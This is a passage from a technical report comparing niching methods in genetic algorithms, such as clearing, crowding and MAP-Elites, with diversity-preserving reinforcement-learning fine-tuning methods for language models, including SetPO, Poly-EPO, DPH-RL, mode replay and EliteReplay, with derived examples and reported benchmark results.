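On the deceptive function with 32 best peaks, clearing kept nearly half of them and unscaled fitness sharing kept none. Both methods reduce the fitness of candidates in crowded niches, but only sharing reduces the fitness of the best candidate in the niche. Crowding, a third family of niching methods, controls which existing candidate a new one may replace and doesn't alter fitness.

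### How clearing works

Pétrowski (1996), in *A clearing procedure as a niching method for genetic algorithms*, replaced the even division of fitness sharing with a winner-takes-all rule. In each generation, before selection, the algorithm does the following:

1. It sorts the population by fitness, best first.
2. The candidate at the top is a winner and keeps its fitness.
3. The algorithm looks for candidates within the clearing radius of that winner. It lets the best of them keep their fitness until the niche has reached its capacity, and sets the rest to zero.
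4. It moves down to the next candidate whose fitness is still above zero and repeats step 3.

If the capacity equals the population size, clearing has no effect and the algorithm is an ordinary genetic algorithm.

Suppose six candidates lie on a line with a peak of height 1 at position 0.20 and a peak of height 0.5 at 0.70. The table shows the results of sharing and clearing, calculated for this report. Both methods use a radius of 0.1, and sharing uses a triangular sharing function.

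| Position | Fitness | Shared fitness | Clearing, capacity 1 | Clearing, capacity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |

Fitness-proportional selection gives the higher peak 67% of the next generation in all three cases. Sharing spreads those places over four candidates, so the best one gets 19% of the total. Clearing with a capacity of 1 gives that candidate the full 67%.

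In *A New Selection Operator Dedicated to Speciation* (1997), Pétrowski argued that selecting among the winners by fitness is harmful because it makes the niches compete and the lower ones disappear. His alternative gives every winner the same expected number of offspring, or three each in the example. It lost peaks less often in his experiments. He also found that a capacity of 1 worked best, since larger niches gather candidates on the high peaks. To protect good solutions from crossover, he used elitism, copying winners with above-average fitness unchanged into the next generation.

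### How crowding works

Cedeño and Vemuri's *Analysis of Speciation and Niching in the Multi-Niche Crowding GA* traces crowding to a 1970 rule that let a child replace a parent only if the child was fitter. Kenneth De Jong generalised the idea in 1975. For each newcomer, his algorithm draws a small random sample of the population and replaces the member most similar to the newcomer.

De Jong often used samples of only two or three candidates. Samples this small lead to replacement errors, in which a newcomer removes a candidate from a different niche. With five equally full niches, a sample of three contains no candidate from the newcomer's own niche 51% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a sample of 15 (calculated here).

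Mahfoud's deterministic crowding compares children with their parents, so it needs no sample of the population. Two parents produce two children, and the algorithm pairs each child with one parent so that the pairs are as similar as possible. A child replaces the parent it is paired with only if the child is fitter.

Restricted tournament selection, which Georges Harik published in 1995, again uses random samples, but each child replaces the most similar member of its sample only if the child is fitter.

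Cedeño and Vemuri's own method, multi-niche crowding, draws several samples for each newcomer. It picks the most similar candidate from each and replaces the least fit of those picked. It also uses similarity to choose mates. In a population of n, the chance that a sample of s yields the candidate with r closer neighbours ahead of it is

((n − r)ˢ − (n − r − 1)ˢ) / nˢ.

With larger samples, replacement and mating therefore occur more often within a niche. None of these methods needs a niche radius, but those that draw samples need a suitable sample size.

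### The five-peak comparison

Sareni and Krähenbühl compared clearing, sharing, deterministic crowding and restricted tournament selection on the same two five-peak functions they had used to test selection schemes, again without mutation. They set clearing's capacity to ten in the test with 100 candidates and to two in the test with 30.

Clearing did best, finding the peaks reliably and dividing the population among them almost in proportion to their heights. Sareni and Krähenbühl attribute this to recombining winners from different niches, which produces many new candidates without risking the old ones. The result depends on choosing the radius and capacity well. They also gave clearing an elitist strategy that preserved the best member of each niche, so some of its lead may come from elitism.

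Sharing also worked well on these easy functions. Both crowding methods divided the population less evenly because they change it as little as possible, which makes the final distribution depend strongly on the initial one.

On one of the functions, deterministic crowding found all five peaks early but then lost the third. Candidates there gradually moved to the fourth peak, and none were left by generation 200. Replacement errors at the edges of the niches caused this. For example, a parent low on the slope of the third peak can have a child near the fourth summit. If the child is still closer to that parent than to the other, it replaces that parent because it is fitter, and the third niche shrinks. Restricted tournament selection was less prone to these errors and beat deterministic crowding throughout, but only with a sample size that Sareni and Krähenbühl had tuned for each function.

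### What theory says about clearing

In *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018) proved when clearing succeeds for an algorithm that adds one mutated candidate per round and removes the worst candidate. They studied strings of n bits whose fitness depends only on the number of ones.

The choice of distance measure can determine how quickly clearing finds the best solution. Suppose fitness depends only on the number of ones in a string of n bits. If strings with the same number of ones count as similar, there are only n + 1 niches. A population of n + 1 times the niche capacity has room for all of them and never loses a winner, so clearing solves any such problem in polynomial time. If distance is instead the number of differing bits and niches are small, clearing can take exponential time. Every distinct string is then its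 own niche, so strings of equal fitness can fill the whole population. With 30 bits, for example, about 155 million strings have 15 ones. A diversity bonus that treats every rewording as a new answer has the same weakness.

With larger niches, clearing finds both best solutions of TwoMax (all ones and all zeros) in polynomial expected time, but only if the population is large enough. For strings of n bits, a population of n²/4 times the capacity is enough, or 2,500 candidates for 100 bits and a capacity of 1. The population must grow at least almost in proportion to n, because in smaller populations the offspring of a winner at one best solution repeatedly take over before any candidate can escape to the other slope.

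Fitness sharing needs only three candidates on the same problem. Its scores rise slightly as a candidate moves away from a crowded summit, which gives the search a direction. Clearing sets the score of every loser in the niche to zero, so selection can't favour any of them until one leaves the niche radius. Clearing's advantage in experiments therefore doesn't extend to every problem.

Deterministic crowding also finds both solutions with high probability if its population is large enough, according to earlier work that Covantes Osuna and Sudholt review. Each line of descent mostly climbs the slope where it started, so the main risk is that they all start on the same side. With ten candidates, the chance of this is about 0.2% (derived here).

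### Clearing a group of rollouts

Clearing carries over directly to fine-tuning. Training would sort a group's rollouts into modes, keep the reward of the best rollout in each mode and set the other rewards to zero. The results in this subsection are derived for this report.

If all rollouts in a mode are equally good, clearing and sharing give the mode the same total reward. For example, a mode with five correct rollouts receives one reward of 1 under clearing and five rewards of 0.2 under sharing. In the softmax model, where all rollouts in a mode push the same logit, the two methods then produce the same update if training only subtracts the group mean. They differ when quality varies within a mode, because clearing reinforces only the best rollout.

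They also differ once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With eight correct rollouts split between two modes, the smaller mode's rollouts have the following total advantages.

| Split | Sharing | Clearing, capacity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7–1 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| 6–2 | 3.46 | 1.15 |
| 5–3 | 3.87 | 0.58 |
| 4–4 | 0 | 0 |

Under sharing, the push again grows until it drops to zero at a tie. Clearing always leaves two rewards of 1 and six of 0 in the group, so the standard deviation is constant and the push shrinks smoothly.

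Clearing has the drawback of adding noise when rewards are right-or-wrong, because the winner among several correct copies is arbitrary and the others receive the same reward as a wrong answer. A cleared candidate in a genetic algorithm merely leaves no offspring, but in fine-tuning a negative advantage lowers the probability of a correct solution and of others like it.

### SetPO and credit for a second copy

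A set-level reward scores a group of outputs as a whole. If the reward counts distinct modes, a second copy of an answer adds nothing to the score, as under clearing with a capacity of 1.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version of this idea. It embeds each rollout and measures its average similarity m to the others, from 0 to 1. The group's diversity is the average of −log(1 + m) over its rollouts. A rollout's credit is the group's diversity minus the diversity of the group without that rollout. Training multiplies this credit by a weight λ and adds the result to the advantage after GRPO has standardised the rewards. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar leave-one-out credit for models that design biological molecules.

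Suppose similarity is 1 within a mode and 0 between modes. In a group of eight, a rollout that is alone in its mode gets a credit of 0.151. If the mode has two rollouts, each gets 0.082, so the second adds little to the mode's total, which is now 0.164. With three, the total falls to 0.097, and at an even split it is almost zero (calculated here). SetPO resembles both clearing and sharing in this respect. Its push towards diversity also shrinks near balance, because training adds the credit after standardisation.

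SetPO also gives wrong rollouts credit for diversity, but the credit is small. In a group of seven identical correct rollouts and one unusual wrong one, the GRPO advantages of the correct and wrong answers differ by 3.02, and SetPO narrows that gap by 0.17λ. The wrong answer would have the higher advantage only if λ exceeded about 17 (calculated here).

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on school mathematics problems, with six rollouts per prompt. The table shows average pass@1 over six benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens.

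| Base method | 1.5B, alone | 1.5B, with SetPO | 7B, alone | 7B, with SetPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 43.4 | 46.7 | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| GSPO | 43.2 | 45.2 | 48.4 | 51.1 |
| DAPO | 44.7 | 46.7 | 51.7 | 53.8 |

The paper lists the 7B model's gain over GRPO on AIME 2024 as 8.2 points, but the scores beside it, 15.4 and 21.6, differ by 6.2. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so SetPO cannot act on those groups under DAPO.

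The Countdown results are better evidence about diversity because they count different correct expressions. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and seven rollouts per prompt found at least two correct answers on 351 problems, and SetPO raised the number to 415. On those problems, GRPO averaged 2.3 distinct answers and SetPO averaged 3.5. With only three rollouts per prompt, SetPO still did so on 403 problems, with an average of 3.2 distinct answers. Even a very small group can apparently provide a useful diversity signal when answers differ in many small ways.

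### Polychromic objectives

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and give every member of a set the same credit. Their polychromic objective scores a set of n outputs as

(average reward) × (fraction of the outputs that are distinct),

with a diversity of zero if all the outputs are alike. They form sets of four from eight rollouts. A repeated output adds nothing to the second factor, as under clearing. But an unusual failure can gain from the successes around it, whereas clearing never raises a candidate's fitness.

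Hamid and colleagues tested the objective on small grid worlds, where an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball. Two attempts count as distinct if they visit different sets of rooms. They built the objective into PPO, the reinforcement learning method on which GRPO is based, and compared it with plain PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler method. The table shows success rates in per cent.

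| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

REINFORCE with an exploration bonus was slightly ahead on Synthseq and Four Rooms. Polychromic PPO kept solving new configurations up to about 80 attempts, while the other methods levelled off at about 20. When Hamid and colleagues moved the agent's starting point to a different room, polychromic PPO succeeded on 60.6% of Goto tasks, compared with 21.1% for PPO.

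*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the objective to language models. A judge model clusters the rollouts by strategy, and the method scores many overlapping sets of rollouts drawn from the same group. A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

In the earlier group of three correct and five wrong rollouts, with sets of four, the rare correct rollout gets +0.096 and each common correct one gets +0.060. Each common error gets −0.053, while the lone error gets only −0.004. If seven correct rollouts share one strategy and a single wrong rollout uses another, the wrong one gets +0.063 and each correct one gets −0.009, so training reinforces the only mistake in the group. All these figures were calculated for this report.

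Orney and colleagues intend this optimism, because a promising strategy may need practice before it works. In the earlier example of a deceptive problem, it would help the careful method, which differential smoothing discourages. But it also rewards some errors on problems with few correct strategies. If there is one correct strategy and one way to fail, the policy that maximises the Poly-EPO score for sets of four is correct only 79% of the time. The version that gives uniform sets a diversity of zero lowers this to 63%. With two equally common correct strategies, an occasional distinct error still raises the score, but with three it doesn't (derived here).

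Hamid and colleagues similarly prove that once any single successful action has enough probability, the objective stops favouring it. They present this as protection against collapse, but the proof also covers the case where that action is the only correct one.

Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 53,000 mathematics problems. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus a bonus that shrinks as a rollout's cluster grows, much as in fitness sharing. The bonus used the same judge and clusters as Poly-EPO. With 32 or more samples per problem, the untrained model solved more problems than either comparison model. Poly-EPO's pass@k rose faster with the number of samples, with gains of up to 20%.

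During training, the number of strategies among correct answers fell under GRPO, stayed level with the bonus and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. The same judge model produced the clusters for both the reward and this measurement, so the rise is weaker evidence than the pass@k results. Poly-EPO also matched or beat the others when the most common of several answers was taken as the final one. Occasional errors would not show up in that test if they were scattered over different answers.

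### Comparing an output only with its own kind

In fine-tuning, the closest counterpart to crowding is an advantage computed by comparing a rollout only with others in its mode. *All Roads Lead to Rome* does this by computing advantages within clusters, though it also adds a diversity reward.

Without such a reward, the advantages in each mode add up to zero, so in the softmax model training can improve the answers within a mode but doesn't change the mode's total probability. Even a mode in which every rollout is wrong survives, because all its advantages are zero (derived here). Crowding in an evolutionary algorithm similarly lets low peaks keep their populations.

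A penalty for moving away from the starting model has a related effect, since it keeps the final distribution close to the initial one. By analogy with crowding, fine-tuning that stays close to the starting model should retain old modes but create few new ones.

### DPH-RL and the choice of divergence

The usual KL penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own samples. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework called DPH-RL, which replaces this penalty with divergences that average at least partly over samples from the starting model. These samples are easy to get, unlike samples from an ideal target distribution.

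Before training, the starting model answers each prompt eight times. If it gets at least six or seven right, depending on the model family, the prompt becomes a candidate for an anchor set. One more sampled answer, which must be correct, is then stored. Training applies only the divergence term to these prompts, and ordinary reinforcement learning with no divergence penalty to all the others. One version, DPH-F, uses the forward KL divergence, which in effect trains the model to keep giving the stored answers. Another, DPH-JS, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

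Li, Zhou and colleagues state that reverse KL in theory forces the policy onto one high-probability solution. At its optimum, though, equally rewarded outputs keep their original proportions. The difference lies in how each penalty treats a mode that is disappearing. If a mode has probability q in the starting model and p in the policy, the two penalties push its logit upwards by

forward: η(q − p)

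reverse: ηp(D − log(p/q)),

where η is the weight of the penalty and D is the current reverse KL divergence. Suppose q is 0.1 and p has fallen to 0.001, with all other outputs keeping their relative proportions. The forward penalty then pushes about 20 times as hard as the reverse one. As p approaches zero, the reverse push vanishes but the forward push approaches ηq. If the starting model never produced the mode, q is zero and the forward penalty can't create it (all derived here).

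Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They tested it on Bird (the benchmark it was trained for), Spider (a different set of database questions) and six mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics column averages pass@k with 8 to 64 samples. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
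| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Retention improved, as expected from crowding, most clearly outside the training task. On Bird, the training task, reverse KL kept pass@16 as high as DPH-F did. On mathematics, reverse KL did much worse than DPH-F, whose average score did not drop even though all its anchor prompts were database questions.

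DPH-RL also removes easy prompts from reinforcement learning, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. Two other results suggest that the divergence itself matters. Raising the weight of the Jensen–Shannon term from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%. Within a family of divergences between the reverse and forward versions, moving from near the reverse end to near the forward end raised the score on Spider from 80.1% to 83.6%.

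Li, Zhou and colleagues used the strongest anchor when they applied both the divergence term and the reward to every training prompt. Pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below that of ordinary GRPO.

The results give less support to the prediction that few new solutions appear. Li, Zhou and colleagues separated the problems the starting model had solved in eight attempts from those it hadn't. Models trained with GRPO and DAPO could still solve only about 85% of the first group, while those trained with the DPH methods kept more. The DPH methods also led in newly solved problems, with DPH-JS ahead on Bird and DPH-F on Spider. This is consistent with the reasoning behind the prediction, because DPH-RL anchors the model only on prompts it has mastered and lets it explore on the rest.

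These rates count problems, not modes, and chance affects them. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time succeeds at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time (calculated here), so even an unchanged model tested twice would appear to lose some problems and gain others.

The results also depended on the starting model. Training on mathematics lowered Llama's average pass@k from 55.1% to 54.4% with DPH-F and 51.8% with GRPO. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 65.4% to 70.7% with DPH-JS and 67.7% with GRPO. On AIME 2025, however, none of the trained Qwen models matched the starting model, which solved 56.7% of the problems within 64 attempts, compared with 53.3% for DPH-JS. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe this dependence on the starting model as a limitation that DPH-RL shares with GRPO, since a model has few correct solutions to preserve on problems it can barely solve.

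## Archives that keep one example of each behaviour

Fitness sharing, clearing and crowding all act on the current population, so they lose a solution permanently when its last copy disappears. Quality-diversity algorithms also keep an archive of good solutions, with one or a few for each kind of behaviour. DPH-RL trains on stored answers from the starting model, which form a limited archive with only one answer per prompt. Two methods published in October 2026 store a separate example of each way of solving a problem and keep training on all of them.

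### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, the simplest quality-diversity algorithm. The user chooses a measure of quality and a behaviour descriptor, which is a short list of measured features. For a robot, quality might be speed, and the descriptor might be height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random solutions in the grid and then repeats four steps:

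1. Choose a filled cell at random and copy its occupant, called an elite.
2. Alter the copy by mutation or crossover.
3. Measure the quality and the descriptor of the new solution.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, or the new solution is better than the occupant, put the new solution there and discard any old occupant.

The first tall, light robot gets a cell even if it is slow. A much faster robot that is short and heavy can't displace it, because the two don't compete for the same cell.

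Under fitness sharing, a niche survives only while current members occupy it. In the earlier example with 12 candidates, the lower peak lost all its members by chance about once in 130 generations. MAP-Elites replaces an elite only when it finds a better solution with the same behaviour. It also gives every filled cell the same chance of producing offspring, whatever the quality of its elite, whereas fitness sharing gives higher peaks more offspring.

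Niching methods look for peaks, while MAP-Elites looks for the best solution in every region, including regions that contain no peak.

Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The descriptor consisted of a network's connection cost and its modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and its best network was also better. They suggest that diversity helped the search because the task is deceptive. An elite's ancestors had often come from distant parts of the grid, which means that a solution of little use in itself can lead to a good one elsewhere. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

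### Local competition and the number of cells

Novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2011, came before MAP-Elites and, unlike it, has no grid. It scores each candidate on its distance from its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour and on how many of those neighbours it outperforms. A multi-objective selection method then uses both scores. In its first applications, according to *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017), it evolved virtual creatures ranging from slow, massive four-legged ones to fast, light one-legged hoppers, because it compared speed only between similar bodies.

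Rewarding individuals for being far from their neighbours can cause a population to cycle, filling an empty region, moving on and later returning. Novelty search keeps a record of past behaviours to limit this cycling. Mouret and Clune argue that MAP-Elites avoids it altogether because its archive is also its population.

A drawback of the grid is that the number of cells multiplies with every added feature. With five ranges per feature, two features give 25 cells, six give 15,625 and ten give about 9.8 million. If a search evaluates 100,000 solutions on the largest grid, nearly all land in an empty cell and stay there regardless of quality, so selection practically stops (calculated here). Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up…*, avoid this by fixing the number of cells in advance. They spread that many points evenly through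 the descriptor space and assign each solution to the nearest point.

### Mode replay

A policy needs a memory of past behaviours because it learns only from what it samples. As a mode becomes rare, its chance of appearing in a sampled group and the expected update to its logit both approach zero.

d'Aliberti and colleagues propose mode replay as a remedy. It keeps a buffer, initially empty, for each training prompt. The algorithm stores a correct rollout only if the buffer doesn't already contain its mode identifier. Unlike elites, stored answers are never replaced by better ones, because a right-or-wrong reward cannot rank correct answers. A buffer holds up to 16 modes and never drops one, so it cannot add modes found after it is full.

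At each update, the algorithm also takes the next non-empty buffer in a fixed rotation and adds the loss

−(1/k) Σ (log-probability of a stored answer / its length in tokens),

where k is the number of stored modes. Reducing this loss makes the stored answers more likely. Each mode counts equally, however often the policy has found it. The loss is multiplied by λ = 0.1 and a scaling factor, which together give it a tenth of the weight of a lone correct rollout in a Dr. GRPO group. It doesn't depend on advantages, so it still acts when every new rollout is correct or every one is wrong.

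In the softmax model, replay pushes a stored mode's logit in proportion to 1/k − p. By this report's own derivation, the forward KL penalty in DPH-RL has the same form, but with the mode's share in the starting model replacing the equal share 1/k. As p approaches zero, the replay push approaches a constant. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in this idealised setting, no stored mode's probability can fall to zero if the buffer stays fixed.

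That guarantee doesn't prevent one mode from becoming much more likely than the others. Suppose two stored modes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the policy fails with probability F. Dr. GRPO widens the gap between their logits in proportion to F(p₁ − p₂), while replay narrows it in proportion to (λ/G)(p₁ − p₂). Replay is stronger only when F is below λ/G, which is 0.6% at the published settings. Until F falls that low, the gap keeps growing. Afterwards, the stored modes move towards equal shares, and replay makes any correct mode missing from the buffer less likely (derived here for one-token answers).

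### Results on ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues added replay to two methods. Re:Dr combines it with Dr. GRPO. Re:Max combines it with MaxRL, which divides advantages by the group's mean reward and so gives successes more weight when they are rare. On the half-billion-parameter model, averaged over ModeBench's five tasks, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% over Dr. GRPO and had 1.9 times as many effective modes.

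Dr. GRPO had collapsed to about one effective mode, so 1.9 times as many modes is only about two. The comparison also combines the effects of replay and MaxRL, so the table shows the gain from adding replay to each method separately. Diversity here is the chance that two correct answers differ in mode.

| Model | Re:Dr over Dr. GRPO, pass@8 | Re:Dr over Dr. GRPO, diversity | Re:Max over MaxRL, pass@8 | Re:Max over MaxRL, diversity |
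| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.337 | +0.294 | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.442 | +0.271 | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.279 | +0.134 | +0.154 | +0.088 |

Most of the 90% therefore comes from replay. The diversity gains are smaller on the two larger models.

The gains in accuracy are surprisingly large for a method meant to preserve alternatives. This is partly because ordinary training often stalled for lack of groups with both right and wrong answers, and replay still provides a training signal in those cases. Tuning the ordinary method, Dr. GRPO, helped it, but when d'Aliberti and colleagues used the learning rate that gave it the highest pass@8, Re:Dr still led in diversity by 0.709 on graph colouring and 0.473 on PantryPlan. Replay added only 1.1% to the running time on the smallest model.

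A test on a 7-billion-parameter model covered four tasks, with one training run per method on each task. Average pass@8 was 0.447 with MaxRL and 0.787 with Re:Max. The largest difference was on MathIR, where MaxRL's pass@8 fell from 0.227 before training to zero, while Re:Max reached 0.744. But Re:Max's diversity there was only 0.017, so replay had preserved the ability to solve the problems but not a range of solutions. On PantryPlan the two methods had similar results, with MaxRL slightly more diverse.

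More varied answers also helped when a task changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers to a problem and then withdrew one option, such as a colour or an ingredient. The chance that at least one answer still worked was 20 percentage points higher with Re:Dr than with Dr. GRPO on graph colouring, and 8 to 10 points higher on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan. There was little difference on MathIR.

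### Remembering and balancing

Replay both keeps past successes and gives every mode equal practice. d'Aliberti and colleagues separated these effects with a version that stores only the first correct mode found for each prompt. The averages below cover all five tasks on the half-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Pass@8 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.444 | 0.004 |
| Replay of one mode per prompt | 0.707 | 0.218 |
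| Re:Dr | 0.796 | 0.372 |

Storing a single answer produced 58% of the diversity gain. For any one prompt, the softmax model predicts a loss of diversity, because repeatedly practising one answer should make the policy converge on it. But the test prompts were new, so the diversity must have come through the shared weights. This probably happened because the stored answers differed from prompt to prompt, which kept the model from learning to answer every prompt the same way.

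To test equal practice, the team compared Re:Dr with a version that weighted each stored mode by how often the policy had found it. On graph colouring, equal weights gave about 0.6 more modes per prompt in eight samples and raised pass@8 by 6.6 percentage points. Over all five tasks, the gain was 0.32 modes per prompt, with no clear change in pass@8. The gain on graph colouring shrank to 0.23 modes with the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.08 with the 3-billion-parameter model.

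### Comparison with other diversity methods

The same ModeBench experiments compared replay with several methods from earlier sections. They used the half-billion-parameter model, the easiest level of each task and five random seeds. Compared with Dr. GRPO, Re:Max raised average diversity by 0.320, GAPO by 0.225 and SetPO by 0.066. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, a bonus for modes that had rarely appeared, and MaxRL without replay each raised it by 0.02 or less.

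GAPO, which lowers the reward for modes that are common in the current group, was the strongest method on PantryPlan. It raised diversity by 0.653 there and by 0.340 on Countdown. SetPO also had its clearest diversity gain on PantryPlan (0.266), and it raised pass@8 on the Python task from 0.338 to 0.834. GAPO and SetPO helped mainly on a few tasks, whereas Re:Max and Re:Dr improved both accuracy and diversity more broadly.

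The weak result for Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization is consistent with the earlier derivation, which showed that the method slows collapse but does not reverse it. The method also had little credit to redistribute on most of these tasks, because few groups contained both right and wrong answers.

*RLEP* (2025) is a closer comparison because it also replays past successes, but in proportion to how often they occurred. Its stored answers came from a fixed pool that averaged barely more than one mode per prompt, and it hardly improved diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues let the pool fill with the model's own successes during training, average diversity rose to 0.133, a gain about 35% as large as Re:Dr's. This version also gave replay less weight on prompts the model had nearly mastered, whereas Re:Dr keeps the weight fixed, so balancing doesn't account for the whole difference.

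The ranking may not hold for larger models, because the half-billion-parameter model often collapsed so completely that there was little variety in the current samples that some methods rely on. d'Aliberti and colleagues also used fixed settings for the rival methods without tuning them for ModeBench.

### Replay against a KL penalty

A KL penalty is a simpler way to retain old answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues tried six strengths, from β = 0.001 to 0.3, on the half-billion-parameter model. The table compares the strongest penalty with Re:Dr on two tasks.

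| Task | Diversity, KL penalty | Diversity, Re:Dr | Pass@8, KL penalty | Pass@8, Re:Dr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the KL penalty was better than replay on both accuracy and diversity. The untrained model already had a diversity of 0.91, which the penalty preserved. On MathIR, the reference model was neither accurate nor diverse, and staying close to it prevented learning. On graph colouring, the penalty did not match replay's combination of accuracy and diversity at any strength. A KL penalty is therefore a good choice when the starting model is already varied and fairly accurate, while replay can build on modes that the model discovers during training.

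### What counts as a mode, and what sampling finds

Mode replay needs a reliable rule for telling modes apart, and ModeBench's programs provide one, but the measured gain depends on how finely the rule separates answers. On the second level of the Python task, Re:Dr found 0.43 more modes than Dr. GRPO in eight samples. The gain fell to 0.08 when d'Aliberti and colleagues treated a divisor and its partner (such as 3 and 6 for the number 18) as the same answer.

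Standard mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a buffer can hold just one mode per problem. Replay also helped on these benchmarks, which is consistent with the single-answer experiment. On AMC23, Re:Dr reached a pass@32 of 0.850, recovering most of what Dr. GRPO had lost. Re:Dr also beat Dr. GRPO on the other five benchmarks. Adding replay to MaxRML made little difference on the four benchmarks tested.

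Replay can't store a mode that the policy never samples, so finding more modes requires a search. After training, the buffers held between 1.2 and 6.9 modes per prompt on average, depending on the task, so their capacity of 16 was rarely the limit.

### EliteReplay

In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) add that search by running MAP-Elites before training. Their task is to turn a question into a query in the database language SQL. Several queries can return the right result, for example by joining two tables or nesting one query inside another.

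The algorithm builds an archive of queries for each of 1,000 training questions. Each cell in the archive combines one of 24 general approaches with structural features of the query. A second language model assigns the approach. The untrained model first answers each question eight times. The algorithm then picks an approach that the archive lacks, shows the model a query already in the archive and asks for a new one that uses the chosen approach. A correct query goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses. If that cell already holds a query, the algorithm keeps the shorter one.

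After 64 such attempts per question, the number of filled cells had risen from 1,132 to 2,708. Moussa and colleagues selected 1,500 elites and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a loss that was 95% GRPO and 5% replay. They also tested a random archive, made from the same number of ordinary samples, and a version that trained on the elites first and then used GRPO alone. The table shows results on the Bird benchmark. The last column counts correct strategies per question, where a strategy is a distinct query structure.

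| Training | Pass@128 | Strategies in 128 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Elites first, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with random replay | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Training on the elites beforehand had no lasting effect on diversity. GRPO evidently collapses even from a varied starting point, so the archive has to stay active throughout training. Random replay provided more than 70% of EliteReplay's gain in strategies over GRPO, and the search added the rest. As with mode replay, reusing past successes helped more than choosing them well.

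EliteReplay kept 62% of the untrained model's correct strategies on Bird, while GRPO, SetPO, MaxRL and DPH-F kept 34% to 39%. DPH-F stored only one answer for each of 301 questions that the model had mastered, so it could not protect several strategies for one question. EliteReplay's single-answer accuracy was 52.5%, at the lower end of the trained models' range (52% to 56%) but about twice the untrained model's 25.3%.

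Moussa and colleagues measured strategies from the structure of each query, without using the labels that guided the search. This measure still overlaps with those labels, because the archive's cells also depend on features such as joins and nested queries. A more independent test used ambiguous questions. For example, "employees of a department" could mean current employees or everyone who ever worked there. In 128 samples, EliteReplay gave correct queries for both meanings on 27.0% of questions, compared with 14.2% for the best other trained model and 4.2% for GRPO. The untrained model did so on 37.0%, so training with replay still reduced the model's range. All these results come from one model and one kind of task.

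### Archives of training problems

Researchers have also used archives to create varied training data. An early example is *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model as the mutation step of MAP-Elites. The search produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that build simulated walking robots, a kind of program absent from the model's original training data. The researchers then trained a new model on these programs to design a robot for a given terrain.

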